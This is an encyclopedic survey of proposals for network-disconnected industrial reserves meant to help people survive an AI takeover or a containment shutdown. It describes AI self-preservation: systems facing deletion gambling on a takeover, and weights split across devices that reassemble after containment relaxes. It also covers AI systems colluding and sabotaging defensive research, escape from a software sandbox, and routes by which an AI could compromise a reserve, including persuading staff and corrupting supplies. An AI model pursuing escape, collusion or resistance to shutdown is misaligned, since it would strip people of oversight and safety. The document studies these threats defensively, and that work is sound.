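# Disconnected industrial reserves as a safeguard against AI takeover

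## What a disconnected industrial reserve is and who has proposed one

A disconnected industrial reserve is productive capacity, or a stock of goods, kept where no artificial intelligence (AI) system can reach or operate it over a network. It is meant to help people live and rebuild without the machinery they normally depend on if AI systems escape human control, or if governments shut down computing, networks or power to stop them. It could include power generation, the fabrication of parts and equipment, communications, and the production of medicines. As far as the public record shows, no government or company has built one for this purpose, so most of the evidence on whether it would work comes from related fields such as cyber defence, civil stockpiles and mothballed factories.

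### A water utility with its links cut

Suppose a town's water utility uses a supplier's AI system to forecast demand, choose which pumps run overnight and flag odd readings. Utilities already use AI to forecast energy demand, according to HSToday's *Critical Infrastructure and the AI Control Problem*. Now suppose the authorities warn that AI systems of this type have stopped obeying their operators and have got into industrial networks. The utility's staff can't tell whether their own system is affected, so they cut every outside link and switch off the supplier's software, but they still have to supply the town with water.

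From then on, operators cannot assume their screens are accurate. In July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that Iranian hackers had altered the logic inside industrial controllers, so that plants could become unsafe without triggering an alarm. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that operators in that situation see normal displays, so the utility needs instruments that do not depend on the network.

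In *Back to Basics*, a webinar for Florida utilities, Trygar (2022) listed what operators need to run a water plant by hand. They can work out the level in a tank from a pressure gauge, since each pound per square inch represents 2.31 feet of water. A pump's switch has hand, off and automatic positions, and the hand position must be wired straight to the relay that starts the motor. If it runs through the programmable logic controller (PLC, the small industrial computer that starts pumps and moves valves), a corrupted controller can override the operator. Float switches, which start or stop a pump as the water rises and falls, give some automation without the central system, and Trygar recommends testing such circuits at least twice a year. Operators also need paper records, kept in several places, of flow rates, valve positions and chemical doses from days when the plant ran well.

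He also tells two stories, with the utilities' names disguised. At one water plant, lightning wrecked the control system while the newest operator was alone on shift, and he kept up the pressure and chemical feeds by following the written procedures. At a wastewater plant, a motherboard failed at about five in the afternoon. All the equipment stopped, but the monitors kept showing the last normal display. Two operators in succession skipped their rounds, and nobody noticed until a trainee arrived at six the next morning and asked why the plant was so quiet and smelled so bad. The plant took more than three days to recover. These are anecdotes from a training course, but they suggest that operators' habits matter about as much as hardware.

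Human attackers did something close to the imagined case in the last week of July 2026. The FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) reported that intruders had changed the addresses and passwords of controllers at utilities in at least seven US states. Some utilities lost pressure and some had flooding, and the severity depended partly on whether staff could switch to manual operation. Municipal Sewer & Water's *Cyberattacks Target Water Systems in Multiple States* (2026) counted more than 30 targeted systems in Minnesota alone. The Foundation for American Innovation's *America's Sewer Systems Are Surprisingly Vulnerable to Cyber Attacks* argues that AI agents would be well suited to such attacks because the work is repetitive and each target is too small to be worth a person's time.

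A utility operated by hand still depends on things it does not make. Most American water systems run entirely on grid power. In a 2014 resolution quoted in WaterWorld's *Cybersecurity Strategies for Water Utilities*, the American Water Works Association asked utilities to consider backup power or supplies for disruptions of up to 72 hours, or longer where the consequences would be severe. After that, a utility needs deliveries of diesel, and later of treatment chemicals, pump seals and replacement motors, from suppliers that may have disconnected their own networks at the same time. The argument for a reserve that extends beyond any one plant starts from this dependence on suppliers.

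### The basic terms

Operational technology (OT) means the computers and controllers that run physical equipment, as distinct from the office machines that handle billing and email. For decades people thought of these controllers as simple, isolated devices. According to an article from Georgia Tech, modernising power grids turned them into sophisticated computers with internet connections.

An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a system and the outside, though people use the term loosely. In July 2026, test models from the AI company OpenAI broke out of an environment that was supposed to have no internet access and took over servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Computertrends' *Firma řízená agenty* reports a keynote talk in which the cybersecurity entrepreneur Erik Vaughan stressed that the environment was not physically disconnected. The separation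 was a software setting on a shared cloud machine, and the models got round it through one service that the engineers had overlooked. Physical disconnection cannot fail in that way, although people can still carry a laptop or a memory stick across the gap.

Isolation is a connected plant's ability to disconnect from all other networks and keep running. *CI Fortify* (2025), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber defence agency, sets a target of three months. Analog control means control by relays, gauges, valves or circuits that run no software, such as a float switch, which works unattended. Manual fallback means that staff run the process by hand when they have lost their computers or stopped trusting them. It requires someone on site who knows how to work the valves.

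That last condition is easy to satisfy on paper. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) argues that a fallback "that is documented but not resourced is not a control", and that a human fallback counts only if an organisation staffs it, maintains the skills and exercises it often. The Mail & Guardian opinion piece *The Best AI System Is Not the One That Never Fails* (2026) similarly argues that authority to switch off an AI system does little for operators who no longer practise the task, because switching it off may only remove a capability they have come to rely on.

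The 2026 International AI Safety Report defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts that definition. The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) uses a looser definition, in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. An incident that engineers ended in an afternoon might meet RAND's definition, but it would not require an industrial reserve. The stricter definition covers emergencies that could outlast ordinary supplies.

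An AI takeover is a loss of control in which AI systems deliberately take decisive power from people. Many losses of control would not be takeovers. Gruetzemacher's accidental examples include AI systems that interact too fast for anyone to supervise, and societies that depend on AI for so long that they lose the skills to survive without it. Containment measures stop a rogue AI by cutting off the computing, networks, power or factories it depends on. A reserve would have to cope with these measures too, since a government that deliberately blacks out a region cuts power to its hospitals just as an attacker would.

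### Three forms of the idea

Proposals that sound alike can describe quite different things. One is set-aside plant, meaning a generator, workshop or drug line that stands apart from the normal economy and runs only in an emergency. Its great advantage is that it can be completely separate, because no customer, head office or maintenance contractor needs a daily link to it. It can also make things after stocks run out, and a general-purpose machine shop can make parts that nobody thought to store. It cannot match the output of the economy it stands in for, and it cannot start at once unless people have kept it staffed and tested. It also needs raw materials on site, because it can make little without them.

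Disconnectable plant is working plant whose operators can isolate it on demand, as in the water case. Ordinary business pays for its staff, maintenance and deliveries, and it produces at full commercial scale until the emergency and perhaps after it. Its weakness is that it may already be compromised when the emergency comes. The Australian Signals Directorate asks operators to be able to rebuild their vital systems completely, partly because malicious code may arrive before isolation or activate after it. CISA, in its own version of the programme, tells operators to assume that intruders already have some access to their OT, according to Cybersecurity Dive. If the utility has installed an AI system inside its own control network, cutting the outside connection does not remove it. Vaughan's proposal for critical networks bans putting AI inside them for this reason. According to the Australian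 guidance, isolation also breaks automated processes that cross the boundary, which staff then have to do manually.

Stocks of finished goods, spare parts and fuel are the simplest form, since a pallet of filters has no controller to corrupt. They work on the first day and take little skill to use, but they run out, some expire, and they cover only the needs that somebody foresaw. A utility that stored diesel for 72 hours and then isolated itself for the three months in Australia's guidance would run out of fuel with about 87 days to go. Spare parts also keep the other two forms running longer, and under that guidance operators should keep spare equipment nearby and tested copies of firmware and settings offline.

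A serious reserve would probably combine manual operation, stockpiles and set-aside production. A town's water utility would isolate itself and run by hand, using stored chemicals for the first weeks while a set-aside chemical works started up. Removing any one of these would change how long the town had water, so if a proposal offers only one, it is worth asking about the other two.

### Who has proposed what

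The published proposals motivated by AI risk are recent and partial. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) base their argument on the threat of an AI agent that plans and carries out cyberattacks by itself. They say states have reason to build such agents because threatening another country's electricity, fuel and water gives them strong leverage, and that an arms race would push states to field the agents before proper testing. Unlike a runaway drone, which eventually needs fuel and ammunition, an escaped software agent could copy itself, split its parts across machines in many countries and replace whatever defenders delete, so they could never be sure they had removed it completely.

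On that account, utilities might have to work for a long time beside networks they cannot trust. Dubber and Lazar ask for segmented control networks and for water and energy systems that people on site can run. They also ask for what they call analogue redundancies, which are non-digital copies of critical records, manual signalling systems and offline recovery procedures. They do not want a wholesale return to manual operation.

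The paper answers the obvious objections with mixed success. It argues that a large model might not give itself away as it copied itself, since past breaches moved hundreds of gigabytes without timely detection. It doubts that a treaty ban would work because code spreads in a way that fissile material does not. It concedes that nobody had publicly fielded such an agent and that autonomous decision-making in the last stage of an attack was the weakest link. That concession is now dated, because on Vaughan's account OpenAI's test models chained previously unknown vulnerabilities and took over servers in four regions in the Hugging Face episode. But that was a break-in at identifiable companies, and the case for analog fallback depends most on an agent that spreads worldwide and repairs itself, which remains a projection. The paper also offers little on industry and proposes no factories, drug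 plants or fuel stores.

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities across every major operating system and web browser. In response, Micah Steffenson of Idaho National Laboratory, a US Department of Energy laboratory, wrote the essay *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit*, which concludes that defenders can no longer count on keeping pace inside the digital domain. He wants operators to identify the functions that must not fail, then design their systems so that digital commands cannot cause the most catastrophic failures. For example, a mechanical valve can open at a set pressure whatever the controller commands. He too rejects wholesale disconnection.

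Steffenson says this has not happened already because the industries most exposed to sabotage, including energy and water, also have the strongest short-term reasons to stay connected. He believes that rising security bills are making redesign more competitive, but he gives no figures, and the case for voluntary action by utilities depends entirely on that claim. His approach would also do less than a reserve, because the valve keeps the boiler from bursting but the town may still have no heat for a month.

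Other proposals focus on survival. Gruetzemacher argues that resilience would make leaders more willing to authorise a drastic shutdown to stop a rogue AI, because they would expect people to live through it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls for independent backups, alternative communications and replacement capacity before any crisis. It distinguishes the probability *p* of an AI-driven catastrophe on the scale of civilisation from the probability *Q* that humanity comes through one with its survival, civilisation and agency intact. The chance of a catastrophe in which humanity loses any of these is then *p*(1 − *Q*). A reserve would mainly affect *Q*. If *p* were 10 per cent, raising *Q* from 0.5 to 0.75 would cut that chance from 5 per cent to 2.5, as much as halving *p* would. These numbers are illustrative, and no one has estimated how much an actual reserve would change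 *Q*.

Vaughan's 2026 plan is the most specific about physical connections. He would permanently take the control of power grids, water and sewage, national payments, air traffic, emergency dispatch and weapons off the public internet and leave everything else connected. These systems would run on dedicated lines. Where data had to leave, it would pass through a data diode, a device that physically lets information flow only one way. He notes that the US nuclear regulator already requires a diode or an air gap around reactor safety systems. His plan would separate equipment that is in daily use, and it includes no spare capacity.

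Official programmes are larger and much further along, but nearly all of them are designed to protect against hostile states and criminals. The Australian guidance names Chinese, Russian and North Korean hacking groups and ransomware gangs. According to the American Hospital Association (2026), CISA's version is meant to keep services running during geopolitical conflict. RAND's recommendations on loss of control address AI directly, but they focus on detection, escalation and containment and do not include a disconnected reserve. None of the proposals made with AI in mind specifies a reserve's size, site, staff or budget.

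Much of the equipment would help against either a cyberattack or an AI takeover, since a hand switch works the same way whoever corrupted the controller. The assumptions about outside help in plans for cyberattacks are less likely to hold in a takeover. EPA's *Incident Action Checklist* (2024) tells water utilities to train staff in manual operation, which is useful in any emergency. It also tells a utility under attack to call its vendors, the FBI and CISA, and afterwards to reload its software and install patches. In an AI takeover, the phone line, the vendor and the patch might all be compromised.

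## Theoretical arguments about when a reserve would help

Gruetzemacher makes the fullest case that preparing to live through a shutdown would itself reduce the risk from AI. He writes about resilience in general, with food, medicines and power as priorities. He does not discuss a dedicated reserve, but a reserve would be one way to provide that resilience. He gives reasons for some steps of his argument and asserts others without support.

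### Gruetzemacher's argument

He first lists five "survival dependencies" that an AI system needs to keep operating: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production, and the generation and distribution of power. He thinks an advanced system would need all five to function worldwide, though some of them might be enough to sustain it in one region. The list runs roughly in order of how much people would be harmed if the authorities cut each one off, from data centres (least) to power (most). The claim that AI needs these things is well grounded for data centres and power, since software needs computers and computers need electricity. It is less obvious for robots, because today's AI systems run worldwide on hardware that human workers build and repair.

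He allows that the authorities may not know which machines to switch off. A hostile system might have spread to home computers and phones, and governments might then have to disrupt infrastructure indiscriminately. His most severe containment measures, widespread emergency shutdowns of power and production, would probably affect the medical care, food and water of billions of people.

He then divides losses of control into those where regaining control is "extremely costly" and those where it is "impossible". A response plan is useful only in the costly cases. For the impossible ones, he argues, the only useful work is to change the world beforehand so that the same event would merely be extremely costly. He suggests, for example, robots that stop working unless they regularly receive a cryptographic authorisation from people, and power plants with a physical shutdown that no cyberattack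 can bypass. Officials in the middle of an emergency could not easily tell which kind of loss they faced. For these examples, he also assumes that systems which are secure today would resist a superintelligence, and he says it is unclear what organisation could manage listing every such safeguard.

Then comes the claim about leaders, which matters most for a reserve. Gruetzemacher proposes that governments use a given class of containment only when the damage from the incident is at least comparable to the damage from the containment. A simple calculation shows how a reserve enters into this. Let *r* be the probability that an incident left alone ends in a catastrophe of size *L*, let *s* be the probability that a shutdown would prevent it, and let *C* be the harm the shutdown does. Ordering the shutdown is then worthwhile when *r* × *s* × *L* is greater than *C*. Suppose the catastrophe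 would kill everyone, the shutdown has an even chance of working, and it would kill a tenth of the population. Leaders should act once they put *r* above 20 per cent. If reserves cut the toll of the shutdown to a fiftieth of the population, they should act at 4 per cent. (The numbers are invented.)

So the arithmetic supports the view that leaders should be readier to order a shutdown if people can survive it. Gruetzemacher asserts that they would be, but offers no historical case or study of decision-makers as evidence. A leader who orders a blackout is certain to be blamed for the deaths it causes, but may get no credit for preventing a catastrophe. Gruetzemacher is also sceptical about existing government plans for national emergencies, and notes that no state has acted on the research into feeding people after a global catastrophe. If a 4 per cent suspicion justifies a shutdown, governments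 will also order more shutdowns for false alarms. Gruetzemacher raises false alarms as a reason not to automate the most drastic measures, but does not ask whether resilience would make these mistaken shutdowns more frequent.

Gruetzemacher's last step is deterrence. An AI system considering a takeover would face more uncertainty if people could survive a shutdown, because the threat to order one would be more credible. He limits this argument to hostile systems, since an accident cannot be deterred. He asserts nearly all of it without support, assuming that the system would know about the preparations, believe in them, and weigh its chances as a careful strategist would. He also concedes that a system that expects its developers to replace it soon may take significant risks, which weakens the argument considerably.

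Whether a reserve deters a takeover attempt depends partly on how much the AI system values doing nothing. If it values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0 and doing nothing at 60, an attempt is worthwhile only if the chance of success exceeds 60 per cent. A reserve that lowers that chance from 70 per cent to 50 would therefore deter it. If the system expects its developers to delete it next month, doing nothing might be worth only 5. It would then attempt a takeover at any chance above 5 per cent, so the same reserve would not deter it.

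### Survival, restart and deterrence

Gruetzemacher's argument implies that a reserve could keep people alive during a shutdown, help them restart industry afterwards, and discourage an AI system from attempting a takeover.

Survival depends mainly on how much a reserve can supply. People need water, heat, food and medicines every day, wherever they live, so a small facility, however ingenious, does little unless it can supply a large population.

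Restarting after containment is difficult, in Gruetzemacher's account, because the AI may have survived. He describes a system that splits its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) across many consumer devices and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. When governments appear to be relaxing containment, the program reassembles the system, which would run slowly but would have learned from its first failure. The only sure remedy he offers is to keep some containment in place indefinitely, for example by restoring power but leaving networks off. Replacing all network and computing equipment would give nearly complete confidence, but he doubts that any society would do this unless the damage was already close to existential.

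A reserve built for restart would therefore need clean replacements for equipment that a suspicious government would not want to switch back on, such as controllers, switchgear and radios, or the tools to make them. Keeping a town alive takes different supplies, such as chlorine and antibiotics, so a reserve stocked for only one of these purposes would not serve the other.

Deterrence requires little equipment beyond this, but it requires publicity. An AI system cannot take account of a reserve it does not know about, but a reserve is easier to attack if its location and contents are public. Nuclear powers handle a similar problem by making the existence of their submarines public while hiding their positions. A government could likewise publish the results of its exercises and keep the sites secret, although a working chemical plant is hard to hide for long from anything that can read satellite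 images and delivery records.

### How a reserve fares in three scenarios

*An attempt that people contain.* A reserve is most useful in this case, but how useful depends on what the government shuts down. If it shuts down one data centre, nobody needs a reserve. If it cuts networks but leaves the power on, factories can still run, but ordering, payment and delivery fail, and Gruetzemacher expects severe supply shocks after even a few days. He also cites RAND's study of ways to counter a rogue AI, which describes a complete global network shutdown as particularly difficult. If the government cuts power, it also cuts nearly everything else, and he adds that natural gas supplies could be especially vulnerable in cold places in midwinter. The reserve has to last until the authorities find and remove the threat, and nobody has estimated how long that would take.

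For an accidental loss of control, he proposes something closer to the circuit breakers that halt share trading in a crash, which trip automatically and reset quickly. If these safeguards worked, most people would never use the reserve.

A takeover attempt can also fail without anyone stopping it. AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might* argues that making the other side lose is not enough to win a conflict, because both sides can lose. (TAI stands for transformative AI.) An AI that overestimated its independence from human infrastructure could wreck the grid and stop working as a result. The survivors would then have no functioning industry. A reserve would probably help most in this case, because no adversary would be trying to destroy it.

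*Slow dependence on AI.* In this scenario, people hand over more and more work and decisions until they can't take them back, without any attack taking place. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, and argue that people can lose it through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. Their example is a farmer with a great harvest who cannot cook and so goes hungry. They say control requires people to be able to set and change goals; to sense what is happening, decide and intervene; to have enough capacity to cope with disturbances; and to keep the parts of a system working towards compatible ends.

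A reserve makes a society better able to intervene and cope, but only if people can still notice that something is wrong and agree on what they want. *Un-unpluggability*, a LessWrong post about why switching off an AI system may be hard, raises the question of who "we" are and how we would agree to do it. In a slow decline, there would be no clear moment to declare an emergency and activate the reserve. Dependence on AI would also weaken the reserve itself, because the pressures that lead a utility to let an AI system run its pumps would also lead a finance ministry to question paying people to practise running them by hand.

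*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts dependence as an existential problem only once the loss of human influence is permanent, with no realistic means of restoring it. A reserve that kept operating, training people every year and selling some of what it made, would preserve one such means.

A decisive takeover is the impossible case in Gruetzemacher's terms, so by definition a reserve cannot restore human control after one. The best-known fictional version is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its worse ending, the leading AI system releases biological weapons in major cities in mid-2030 and uses drones to kill the survivors, including people in bunkers. Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) quotes and disputes this passage. In that scenario, a reserve would keep its staff alive a few weeks longer. If a takeover instead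 left people alive but powerless, a reserve might make life more bearable, provided the system in charge allowed it to operate. Of the three functions, only deterrence could change the outcome, and it would have to work before the takeover.

### Four ways to reach a reserve without a live connection

The arguments so far assume that people will still control the reserve when they need it. Disconnecting it from outside networks removes the easiest way for an AI to take it over, but four others remain.

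A disconnected site could still be compromised through its deliveries, which include diesel, reagents, replacement controllers, repair manuals and perhaps software on a memory stick. Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, got into a plant that had no internet connection. An AI system that could alter the design files a manufacturer uses for every customer would not need to know where a part was going. The best protection is probably to buy simple equipment early. A steel valve made before AI systems had any role in designing valves is hard to corrupt, and a technician can test it with water and a pressure gauge, which is not possible with a modern controller. Buterin wants manufacturing lines for critical chips to be designed from the start so that others can verify the product, but he says these still have to be built.

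An AI might reach a reserve through its staff, who have phones, debts and families outside it. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, a report for the research institute RAND, Vermeer and Heitzenrater treat persuasion as an uncertain form of attack that also risks exposing the attacker. They recommend requiring several people to approve an action and dividing secrets among several holders.

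Such rules can greatly reduce the risk that an AI system gets the reserve opened. If the system has a 20 per cent chance of winning over any one person, and opening the reserve takes three people, its chance of success is 0.8 per cent, provided the three react independently. They may not, since one convincing forgery of a message from the capital could fool them all at once. The rule also doesn't protect against sabotage. Ruining the insulin or draining the fuel tanks may take only one of the three, and on the same assumptions the system has about a 49 per cent chance of winning over at least one. Requiring more keyholders makes unauthorised opening less likely, but it makes sabotage more likely and increases the risk that one of them cannot reach the site in a real emergency.

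*The authorities who command it.* Somebody has to decide when the reserve starts up, what it makes and who gets it, and an AI system that controls or deceives that person does not need to break in. Cryptography can solve part of this problem. Vermeer and Heitzenrater work through a case in which two people, Alice and Bob, exchange a message while an AI called AIvan tries to intercept it. As AIvan's assumed abilities grow, Alice and Bob move their keys offline, shield their equipment against radio leakage, change to codes designed to resist quantum computers, and finally use a one-time pad. A one-time pad is a truly random key, as long as the message, that both sides hold and use only once. Without the key, no amount of computing can recover the message, because every possible text of that length is equally consistent with what the interceptor sees. A reserve could receive its orders this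 way, with a separate code to prove who sent them. But a pad cannot protect the judgement of the person writing the order, and a minister who wrongly believes that the emergency is over would send an authentic order to reconnect.

The authorities could also undermine the reserve years before any emergency, by cutting its budget or by putting an AI system in charge of its logistics to save money. Buterin proposes local control of physical security instead of centralised command, so that no single capture disables everything. For reserves, that would mean many sites under separate regional authorities. This would make them harder to capture but also harder to coordinate, and some regions would let their sites run down.

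An AI system could attack a reserve physically, using drones and robots, armed forces whose commanders trusted it, or people it had hired. Remote locations and multiple sites offer some protection. Twenty modest sites are harder to destroy than one large one, but each needs its own staff and stores. Of the possible routes of attack, physical force depends most on how far automation has advanced, since an AI system that can't yet field its own machines has to find people willing to attack a water works or a medicine factory.

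All four routes can lead to a reserve's capture as well as its destruction, and a captured reserve could help the AI system that took it. After a shutdown, the system would lack power and production, two of the five things on Gruetzemacher's list, and a site with independent generators and a machine shop has both. Since he allows that some of the five may be sufficient on their own at a local scale, a contained system could use a well-stocked reserve to recover. No published proposal seems to address this risk. Designers could lower it by keeping computing hardware off the site, choosing machine tools that only a person can work, and generating enough power for a town but not for a data centre. These choices would reduce output and favour producing what people need to live over what machines need, which would help people survive but make it harder to restart industry.

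### Whether preparation is futile

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would consider most of this irrelevant. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a chapter on open conflict with a superintelligence called "We'd Lose". On the book's website, *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?* warns that companies may put AI systems in charge of fleets of robots, and that the longer AI systems take to become very capable, the more robots will be available to them. It also argues that a superintelligence might not need robots, because a couple of human assistants with access to a biology laboratory could be enough. It attributes the idea that AI is stuck in a box to a failure of imagination. The chapter's supplementary page, *Resources for Chapter 6*, calls it "a dicey affair" to try to counter, contain or keep up with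 such a system.

One argument against a reserve is that a system much more capable than people would choose when to act, so it would wait until it knew about the reserve and had a way to defeat it. It could use methods the builders had not prepared for. It might not need to find the site, since a pathogen that spread undetected for weeks could infect the staff before anyone closed the gates. So the reserve would protect people only from systems too weak to win. It might even do harm if governments took it as a reason to let AI development continue. This worry is plausible, since Gruetzemacher recommends resilience partly because, unlike a slowdown, it is politically easy.

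Some versions of the argument do not assume superintelligence. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* compares a large population of AI systems, each no better than a skilled human, to a rapidly growing nation on another planet that is trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. The AI systems could win through numbers and resources.

The main reply draws on physical and mathematical limits. In 2025 the RAND researchers Edward Geist and Alvin Moon set out to identify things that even a superintelligent computer could not do. Gruetzemacher takes from their work the principle that defenders can rely on constraints that a superintelligence cannot get round, and so don't have to outsmart it. Vermeer and Heitzenrater build on the same work, and look for limits in computational complexity, information theory and the manipulation of the physical world. They hope to use these limits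 to build protocols as security engineers already do, by stating exactly what the attacker can do and then checking whether the defence holds. They argue that layered defences would use up the attacker's time and energy and raise the chance of detection, though they don't promise perfect containment. They present the whole idea as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

This answers the futility argument well for messages and keys, since the security of a one-time pad doesn't depend on how clever the interceptor is. For persuasion, it improves the odds but guarantees nothing. For pathogens and drones, it offers very little, because no theorem limits how many people a disease can infect. The chance of detection also matters only while somebody can respond. An alarm at the reserve is useful if the government can still cut the power to data centres, but nearly useless after a takeover.

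A different reply seems stronger to me than the one from physics, or at least more relevant to a reserve.

The futility argument assumes that an AI system can wait until it is sure to win, but Gruetzemacher concedes that a system facing replacement may gamble. If developers regularly retire their models, the first serious takeover attempt might come from a system with poor odds and little time. Such an attempt is likely to be destructive and to fail. The possibility of a gamble therefore weakens the case for a reserve as a deterrent but strengthens the case for one as a means of survival and restart.

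### Buterin's case for defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, accepts much of the *AI 2027* story for the sake of argument but disputes its ending. He objects that the scenario gives the leading AI system enormous powers by 2030 while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are, even though it also has cancer and ageing cured by 2029.

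Buterin proposes defending against biological attack with cleaner indoor air, constant passive testing and stronger immune defences. He estimates that better air would cut the transmission of airborne disease by a factor of 4, immediate warning of infection by 3, and a modest boost to immunity in the airways by 1.5. Together these would cut transmission by a factor of 18, and he concludes that a reduction of 10 to 20 times would stop even measles from spreading. A person with measles is usually estimated to infect 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, and an outbreak dies out only when that number falls below one. A tenfold reduction would leave it between 1.2 and 1.8, so the claim holds only near the top of his range and if nearly everyone adopts all three measures.

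Buterin describes the television series *Battlestar Galactica*, in which an enemy disables almost every human ship at once and only ships without networked technology survive. A disconnected reserve is essentially the same strategy. Buterin thinks people can defend their systems better than this, because once defenders also have very capable bug-finding tools, developers will remove flaws before release, at least in software that keeps people alive. His evidence is a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, taken from a survey that an AI research tool compiled. This is weak support for such a large claim. He acknowledges that he is more optimistic than most experts.

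Buterin argues that a high probability that an attack would at least partly fail could deter a system that already holds a powerful position and has a lot to lose. This is a better version of the deterrence argument than Gruetzemacher's because Buterin specifies which systems it applies to. He says his defences depend on local authorities outside the leading AI's control running physical security, on AI being unable to disable every region's defences at once, and on AI not dominating public information so thoroughly that nobody wants to defend themselves.

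The most damaging objection came from abramdemski, a commenter on *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), a repost of the essay on the online forum LessWrong. The commenter pointed out that in the scenario every new defence would come from AI systems, and that the best of those systems are allied with one another. They could fail to invent a defensive technology that would obstruct a takeover, or produce a poor version of it.

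Tom Davidson replied that this would risk exposure. A company could ask its AI system and human experts each for the fifty most promising defences, and treat a good idea that the AI had missed as a sign of sabotage. Kokotajlo doubted that anyone would reach a firm conclusion from such evidence. He argued that people already see AI companies neglect sensible reforms of their own governance and cannot agree whether that shows bad faith. Lukas Finnveden thought a company whose whole staff insisted on the defences would have much more effect than outside critics do, and Kokotajlo conceded that this would be different. He also agreed with Buterin that longer timelines leave more room for defence, and that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one he had written.

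The objection is much weaker against a reserve made of old technology. People invented the float switch, the diesel generator and penicillin without AI, and engineers can check them by methods that predate AI. But old technology can't do what Buterin wants from new technology, such as recognising an unknown virus in the air. A reserve and his defences would thus cover different dangers, and the reserve has the advantage that people can build it before they have to trust anything an AI system designs.

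### What the dispute turns on

Much of the disagreement is about how soon AI systems could manage without human labour. AI Impacts argued that, in an economy like today's, murdering all humans would be suicide for an AI system. People run the power plants, make the replacement parts and do many of the jobs in chip production. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are founding a research group on the safety of robots, similarly write that digital AI acts on the physical world "only through human hands".

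How long that will last is uncertain. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5* points out that people can remotely operate factories, drive cars and perform surgery, and that an AI system with suitable machinery could do the same. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* predicts huge incentives to automate physical work, because automation could relieve hunger and disease and rival states will want the weapons it makes possible. A country that led a fast expansion of automated industry could gain a decisive economic and military advantage.

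A reserve would give workers leverage while AI systems still need them, a use that Gruetzemacher does not mention. A system that depends on people to run its power stations has reason to keep them alive and working, and could most easily coerce them by controlling their food, heat and medicine. If a reserve let people supply those things for themselves, they could refuse to work, somewhat as workers with a strike fund can. This would matter even if the takeover had otherwise succeeded. The leverage disappears once robots can do the maintenance, so extra time helps by allowing more defences, as Buterin argues, but also hurts by putting more robots in the world, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue.

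The other question is whether rival AI systems would side with people. Buterin's position depends on at least one capable system, not far behind the leader, working for its owners. Kokotajlo thinks a six-month lead would probably be too large to overcome, and that making a system trustworthy would set a company back by more than three months. Davidson answered that six months matters little if defences and a takeover both require years of physical construction. Abramdemski added that even hundreds of companies might not produce diverse systems, because they would all use similar training methods and data.

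Finnveden expects that if none of the systems is trustworthy, they will cooperate against humanity and divide the gains. A commenter, GideonF, disagreed, arguing that one of three such systems might do better by helping people defeat the other two in exchange for 80 per cent of all future resources than by accepting a one-third share. Thane Ruthenis replied that people could neither verify nor enforce such a bargain, and that any tool the system gave them for checking it would contain a hidden flaw.

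A reserve would improve humanity's position in that bargain only slightly. People could survive a broken promise for a while, and they would have some equipment that did not come from their new ally. But if the ally defeated its rivals, it would control everything outside the reserve, and the people inside would still depend on its goodwill once their stocks ran low.

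## Simulated crises and models of life without networks

The size of reserve needed depends on how long the emergency lasts and how much stops working. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover attempt or a worldwide shutdown, so estimates come from exercises in which people act out a crisis and from models in which researchers specify a loss and calculate the consequences.

### What an exercise and a model can show

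In a crisis exercise, the organisers invent an emergency and the players decide how to respond. This is a good way to find out what leaders would ask for, what they would not know, and which of their choices would rule out others. An exercise can't show how likely the emergency is or whether a response would succeed, because the organisers make up both the emergency and what happens next.

A model can estimate the size of the harm, which an exercise can't do. For example, researchers might remove all fertiliser from the world's farms in a model and calculate the next harvest. But they choose the loss at the start, so the model can't show whether a rogue AI, or a government fighting one, would ever cause it. They also usually have to assume how people would behave afterwards, including whether governments could ration what was left.

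### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), published by RAND in October 2025, reports the results of an exercise built around a worldwide attack by rogue AI agents. The players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis. The team ran the exercise four times over two months from spring 2025, for two hours each time.

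The 50 participants were seven current or former government principals, ten current or former government staff, and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Officials came from the departments of War, State, Treasury and Commerce and from the intelligence agencies. The report doesn't mention anyone who ran a power grid, a water utility or a hospital.

In the first turn, the players learned of a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted services across the United States. It had struck driverless vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants, and other countries reported similar attacks. Nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that the attackers were uncontrolled AI agents that had spread through digital systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. The agents did not communicate.

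The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If rogue AI agents had launched it, they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks. Since no government could easily do both, the players also looked for steps that made sense whoever was responsible: hardening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and the military, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

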